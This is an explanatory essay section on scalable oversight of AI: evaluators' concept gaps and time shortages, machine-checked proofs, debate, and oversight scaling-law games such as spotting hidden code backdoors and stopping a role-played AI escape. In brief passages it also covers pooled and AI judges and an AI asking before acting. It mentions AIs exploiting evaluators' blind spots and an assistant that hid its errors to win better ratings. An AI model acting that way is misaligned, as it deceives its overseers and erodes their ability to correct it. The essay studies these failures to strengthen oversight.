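People keep up in the second row while learning only about one new concept in a thousand, but fall behind in the last row despite learning more than one in ten. The number of alien concepts inside an AI is therefore a poor guide to whether people can oversee it. A chess program might contain thousands of ideas that no grandmaster has had, but hardly any would matter to someone who only wanted to know whether it followed the rules.

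The result depends heavily on which concepts overseers choose to learn. If overseers of the first AI chose at random, they would need only 1% of the concepts they learned, or about one every eight months, and their backlog would reach about 119 concepts after a year. They can keep up only if they need at least 10 of the 12 concepts (83%) they learn each month.

But people would need a way to tell which concepts matter before they understand them. The AI could tell them, if they trusted it. They could also trace which internal features affect its decisions, as the Alzheimer's researchers did, and ignore the rest. This would shorten the list considerably, but a feature can have a large effect on what an AI does without making its behaviour any better or worse. Unexpected outcomes could also help overseers identify concepts that matter, but only after the event.

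Keeping up would be harder if the first AI's successors acquired concepts faster and people's learning didn't speed up. If the AIs' rate doubled each year, people would need to learn more than 12 concepts a month after about three months. They could divide the work, since no single overseer has to learn everything. This works less well when judging one plan requires several new concepts that different people have learned.

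The calculation is also too optimistic in one respect, because it treats all unlearned concepts alike. Training an AI to win its evaluators' approval tends to make it exploit whichever blind spots remain, so overseers who have learned 95% of the concepts that matter may still approve of bad behaviour far more than 5% of the time.

### Too little time is a different problem

Overseers can also fall behind because they have too much to check, even when they have every concept they need. Teaching them more concepts won't help with this.

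Software companies offer the clearest evidence about the shortage of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a firm that ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

However, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review. Approvals without comment roughly doubled. The reviewers did not get any faster, and the firm kept pace because it began to bypass them with AI review and automatic approval.

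The steady rate of reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is the study's own interpretation, but it doesn't prove that people can oversee AI at twice the speed. A firm reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, so a flaw that nobody can recognise doesn't affect the rate. The rate also misses defects that the firm fixes in other ways, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Most importantly, the reviewers were professional programmers looking at ordinary code. The study shows what happens when they run short of time, but it provides no evidence about whether they could judge code built on concepts they lacked.

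Other evidence suggests that people are paying less attention to code review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the code's author had reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the figure was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who direct many AI agents, the share of changes reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

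Code reviewers increasingly use AI to cope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, 82% had used AI to help them review code. Many used it to understand a change, and a quarter used it to decide which parts to look at first. This saves time, and 89% said they check whether AI comments on the code are valid. But a reviewer who lets an AI choose where to look will find it harder to notice what the AI overlooks.

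Developers can find out whether evaluators lack time or lack a skill or concept by giving them much more time on a sample of cases where the right answer is known. If the extra time corrects most of their mistakes, they were short of time. If they remain just as wrong and just as confident, they probably lack a skill or concept. The evaluators who had three minutes to read a 5,000-token story would presumably have done far better with an hour, but an hour with an X-ray would probably not have taught a radiologist to see what the models detected.

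The two shortages make each other worse, because learning new concepts and reviewing compete for the same hours. Suppose each overseer has 30 hours a week, spends 10 on reviewing and 20 on learning, and the team learns 12 concepts a month. If the reviewing load doubles, as it did at the software firm, only 10 hours remain for learning, and the team learns 6 concepts a month, fewer than the 10 needed to keep up with even the first AI in the table. Automating routine reviews could free those hours, as long as the overseers can judge the automated reviewer.

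## Can overseers judge an AI well without sharing its concepts?

People often judge work they don't understand. A patient can tell that a broken arm has healed without knowing how bone grows. Similarly, overseers who can't learn an AI's concepts in time could try having a computer check the AI's work, having other AIs criticise it, pooling the knowledge of several experts, or relying on the AI to ask before it does something they would object to.

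### Checking a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

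Overseers can verify a proof written in Lean without sharing its concepts, because a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking program only confirms that each step follows the rules and doesn't need to represent why the step is there, so it works equally well on a proof full of concepts that no human has.

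The communities' certificate rests on four findings:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
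4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker also found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind those theorems. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted. At MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had also confirmed that the original compiled and that independent checkers accepted it. Although both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the checking programs determined the results,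 and other people have repeated the checks.

The checkers can have bugs too, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people use several checkers, hoping that a bug in one will not be in another. Breitner also wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

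### What people still had to understand

Somebody still had to know what the computer had proved. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function $\zeta$ of complex numbers:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2, -4, -6, \ldots, \text{ then the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac12.$$

Experts had to confirm that Mathlib's version of this sentence, including its definition of $\zeta$, means what mathematicians mean by it, which is far less work than following the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof.

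It is easy to get a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3.$$

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so this statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People would notice this mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof can pass the computer's check without revealing the mistake. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

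Some statements are also long. The Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines to state on top of Mathlib. In the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it.

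Outside mathematics, exact statements are harder still. Suppose we ask for a program that sorts a list, and we define success as "every item in the output is at least as large as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list would pass. For sorting, it is enough to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. For the robot hand in a simulator, we could require that the ball touch two fingers and rise with the hand, but we would also have to think of adding that the hand must not crush it. For a real vault, we would need a physical model of the building in which to define "the diamond is on the pedestal", and a proof would apply only to that model. Nobody has even a starting definition of "the patients are better off".

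Mechanical checking thus finds any faulty step, however unfamiliar the ideas behind it, but it cannot detect a difference that the statement leaves out. Such omissions matter more for a plan than for a proof, because a plan to cure a disease can achieve exactly what its designers specified and still do harm along the way, while a proof is correct if its conclusion follows, however strange the steps.

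Checking the proof also doesn't explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. People know that it is, but they are still working out why. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright.

### How critics and debate work

If overseers can't state a goal exactly, they have to use judgement, and other AIs may help. A *critic* is an AI that looks for flaws in a piece of work and points them out to the evaluator. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. Both methods rely on flaws often being easier to confirm than to find, as with the faulty First Proof attempt that OpenAI had thought was correct.

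A debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to answer alone. Suppose two AIs disagree about the sum of a million numbers, and the judge can only look up one number at a time and add two numbers together. The AI defending the wrong total has to say what each half of the list adds up to. Either these subtotals don't add up to its total, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. The other AI points to a wrong subtotal, and they repeat the process with that half. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge reaches the right verdict without adding up the list, provided that one of the AIs is able and willing to point to the error each time.

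### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models can oversee stronger ones. They had many pairs of models play four games and gave each model a rating in each role, as in chess. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ is its opponent's, the overseer's chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

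An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore succeeds 1 time in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability scores from Chatbot Arena, and fitted lines to predict what happens when the AI under oversight is much more capable than its overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
|---|---|---|
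| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in debate is hardly more accurate than a coin toss. Debate looks much better than the other games because guessing would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the others.

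These figures assume that developers use the number of oversight steps most likely to succeed. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer succeeds 10 times in 11 against an AI of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Against an AI 800 points more capable, the overseer succeeds 1 time in 11. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. Three or five steps give slightly worse odds. If overseers have no advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't help.

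The detailed results are more encouraging for debate than the 51.7% figure alone. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often against them. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, capability mostly made little difference. A model trained to judge might therefore keep up with very persuasive debaters. In the code game, by contrast, more capable models hid faults more successfully, while more capable reviewers did hardly any better. But this was because the stronger models wrote more faults that worked, not because their faults were harder to spot.

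All the overseers in this study were AIs, and the researchers told their opponents to be deceptive. In the debates, the judge also couldn't see the article the question was about, so the results mainly concern missing information and unequal skill. They are weak evidence about a judge who lacks a concept, because language models that learned from much the same text probably share most of their concepts.

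### Can a critic explain what the judge has no concept for?

One objection to both methods is that critics and debaters have to argue in terms the judge understands. Suppose one AI argues that the robot hand is holding the ball, and the other that the hand is in front of it. Both claims fit the flat video equally well, so a judge who has only the video can't tell which is true. If the judge also had no concept of depth, the second claim would mean nothing to them. Mahran's argument about partitions also applies, because a judge's verdict can depend only on what the judge perceives, no matter how many AIs take part.

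The best reply is that an argument gives the judge something new to perceive. The debaters only have to find one consequence that they disagree about and that the judge can recognise, rather than convey the whole distinction. If the hand is holding the ball, the ball will rise when the arm does, so the judge can ask to see the arm lifted. Similarly, suppose a villager has never heard of germs and can't follow an argument about bacteria. If one AI predicts that people who boil the water from a certain well will stay healthy while their neighbours fall ill, and the other predicts no difference, the villager can still tell which was right.

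This reply is strong when the difference has effects that people can recognise, which covers much of what matters to them. However, people must be able to observe those effects safely and in time. Letting the neighbours drink from a well would test whether the water is safe, but it could poison them. The reply also helps little when people would care about a difference only after learning a new concept. Even if two AIs predicted everything an unusual animal would do when boiled, the judge might still be unable to say whether its inner state counts as pain.

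Debate also works best when a judgement breaks into parts, like the sum. Researchers never found the cue that let models recognise patients' race in X-rays, so a debater couldn't point to it. The judge could still test whether the AI recognises race by giving it a thousand new scans and counting how often it was right. A high score would show that the AI draws a real distinction, but not which other scans it would get wrong.

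### When does another evaluator help?

Overseers can also see more by combining people who know different things. Mahran gives an exact condition for when this works. A new evaluator lets a group draw more distinctions if and only if there are two situations $s$ and $s'$ that every existing member perceives as the same and the new one perceives as different:

$$P_i(s) = P_i(s') \ \text{ for every existing member } i, \qquad P_{\text{new}}(s) \ne P_{\text{new}}(s').$$

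The robot hand again makes a good example. The four outcomes are the same as before, but now a second evaluator watches from the side:

| Outcome | Front view | Side view |
|---|---|---|
| A. The hand holds the ball | Hand over ball | Hand level with ball |
| B. The hand hovers in front of the ball | Hand over ball | Hand short of ball |
| C. The hand is beside the ball, level with it | Hand and ball apart | Hand level with ball |
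| D. The hand is beside the ball, nearer the front camera | Hand and ball apart | Hand short of ball |

The evaluator with the front view can't tell A from B, and the one with the side view can't tell A from C, so neither can recognise a grasp alone. Together they can tell all four outcomes apart. Adding ten more people with the front view would only protect against careless mistakes. A group can therefore distinguish more outcomes than any one of its members, and adding someone who is a worse judge overall may help more than adding a better one.

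The condition is necessary but not sufficient for better judgement. An evaluator who noticed only whether the table was brown or white would also separate situations that the others merge, but that wouldn't help anyone judge a grasp. The group also needs a sensible rule for combining its verdicts. If each evaluator approves whatever could be a grasp, and the group accepts anything that either approves, it will accept B and C as well as A.

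### Experts who can only rule things out

Sometimes no single doctor can diagnose a hard medical case, but a cardiologist may be able to say that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For every question, the overseers pick one expert at random and ask whether the right answer is in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the overseers know the right answer. Otherwise, they can rule out one wrong answer. They then count how often the AI avoids the answers that experts ruled out.

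If the AI's true accuracy is $A$, it is wrong on a fraction $1 - A$ of the questions. When it is wrong, its answer is one of $K - 1$ wrong ones, and the chance that the expert ruled out that particular one is $1/(K-1)$. The AI therefore avoids the excluded answer with probability

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

If each question has four possible answers and an AI avoids the excluded one 92% of the time, its accuracy is $3 \times 0.92 - 2 = 76\%$, which can be calculated without anyone knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

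This takes more labels. The overseers need $\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$ exclusions to match the precision of $n$ right answers. That is about 3.6 times as many in the example above, but 71 times as many if there are 16 possible answers and the AI is right 20% of the time.

The experiments show the same pattern. On summaries of medical research, the estimate was 68.8% from exclusions alone, 70.4% from right answers, and 69.7% from both combined. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions gave 10.8% and right answers 19.4%, but the exclusion estimate was so imprecise that the difference means little. Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising a language model's work on a problem. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on all three sets of questions. However, the researchers tried two ways of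 scoring and reported whichever worked better, which somewhat inflates the result.

No cardiologists took part in the study. The researchers simulated the experts by generating their answers from an answer key, so these experts never made a mistake about their own field. The method also shows how often an AI is wrong but doesn't identify most of the individual errors. For example, if an AI gives a wrong diagnosis and the expert happens to rule out a different disease, the AI's mistake goes unnoticed.

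A more serious problem arises if the right answer isn't on the list, because the method can combine distinctions spread across many people but can't supply one that nobody has. Suppose a patient has a disease that medicine has not yet identified. Every expert would correctly say no, and every answer the AI could choose would be wrong. But with four options, the AI would still avoid the excluded one three times in four, so the formula would put its accuracy on such cases at 25% instead of zero. Asking all four experts would reveal that something was missing.

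### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges are cheaper than experts, so overseers could use many of them, but an extra judge helps only if it catches flaws the others miss. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 1 flaw in 1,000. But if half of each judge's misses are flaws that no AI judge can spot, at least 5% of all flaws would get past them, however many AI judges were added.

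*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how much models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is a misleading measure of this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. The researchers instead measured the overlap in mistakes, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. They found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The second finding is worrying because people are likely to rely on AI judges most when the work is too advanced for people to judge.

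Two models might make similar mistakes only because they share a bias, like that of the small model that answered "yes" to every logic question, and not because they have the same blind spot. Still, the finding suggests that overseers should choose AI judges for their differences as well as their accuracy. They could test each new judge by counting how many known flaws it catches that all the others miss. People who check Lean proofs follow a similar principle when they use programs written by different people. But all of those programs check the same formal statement, so if the statement were wrong, they would all still accept the proof.

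### Asking before acting

In the last method, the AI that draws the distinction could stop and ask whenever it detects something its overseer would want to know about. Tong's game, in which a person and an AI have different private information, shows when this helps.

In Tong's example, a robot in a warehouse is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor can't see this and has no background in robotics. From the operator's point of view, a safe retrieval is worth 430 on average. A dangerous one has a 70% chance of toppling the stack, worth −1,000, and a 20% chance of dropping the item, worth −700, for an average of −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of danger and so expects

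$$0.7 \times 430 + 0.3 \times (-840) = 49.$$

This is above zero, so the operator would let the robot go ahead. If the operator doesn't treat a question from the robot as a sign of danger, they will also answer any question with "go ahead". Asking loses time worth 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. But if both know that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, the operator learns everything necessary from the question and stops the robot.

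The operator doesn't need to know what a shelf bracket is, because the robot has turned a distinction the operator can't draw into one they can, between being asked and not being asked. None of the other methods conveys an unfamiliar distinction with so little effort.

But the robot's questions have to be informative. With these payoffs, the operator should stop the robot if the chance of danger is above 34%. Suppose 5% of retrievals are dangerous, and the robot asks about all of those and some of the safe ones. If it asks about more than roughly 10% of the safe ones, fewer than 34% of its questions will be about dangerous retrievals, and the operator will do better to ignore the questions.

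An operator can also learn from experience. In the example, safe retrievals never topple a stack or drop an item, so a single accident reveals the danger. Learning takes much longer when the signs are faint. Suppose the operator starts with a 5% suspicion that the robot's retrievals are dangerous, and the only visible sign is a minor warning that appears in 20% of dangerous retrievals and 10% of safe ones. Tong's formula implies that the suspicion would take between 51 and 67 retrievals, on average, to pass 34%. If dangerous and safe retrievals look exactly alike to the operator afterwards, the suspicion stays at 5%.

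The game makes the strong assumption that the robot and the operator receive the same reward, so the robot never gains from the operator's ignorance. The robot may be unsure what the operator wants, but it has no goals of its own. The software assistant in Example A, by contrast, learned to hide its errors because silence earned better ratings. If an AI has other goals, the fact that it hasn't asked is no evidence that its plan is safe.

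Even an AI with perfect motives will stay silent about some harms. It can't ask about a danger it hasn't detected, and it has to predict what its overseer cares about. In Tong's example, some operators mind the danger and others don't. Asking is worthwhile only if the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that its operator minds. A robot that put the chance at 10% would let the stack fall without asking, which would be reasonable given what it believed. An AI is probably most likely to misjudge whether people would mind a difference when they have never talked about it because they have no concept for it.

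Developers can partly test whether an AI asks about hazards by arranging some that they understand, such as a damaged shelf, and counting how often it asks and how often it raises a false alarm. Good results would show that the AI asks about hazards people can recognise. Whether it would also ask about hazards people can't recognise depends on how its training generalises. Developers face the same uncertainty when they try to train an AI to report honestly.
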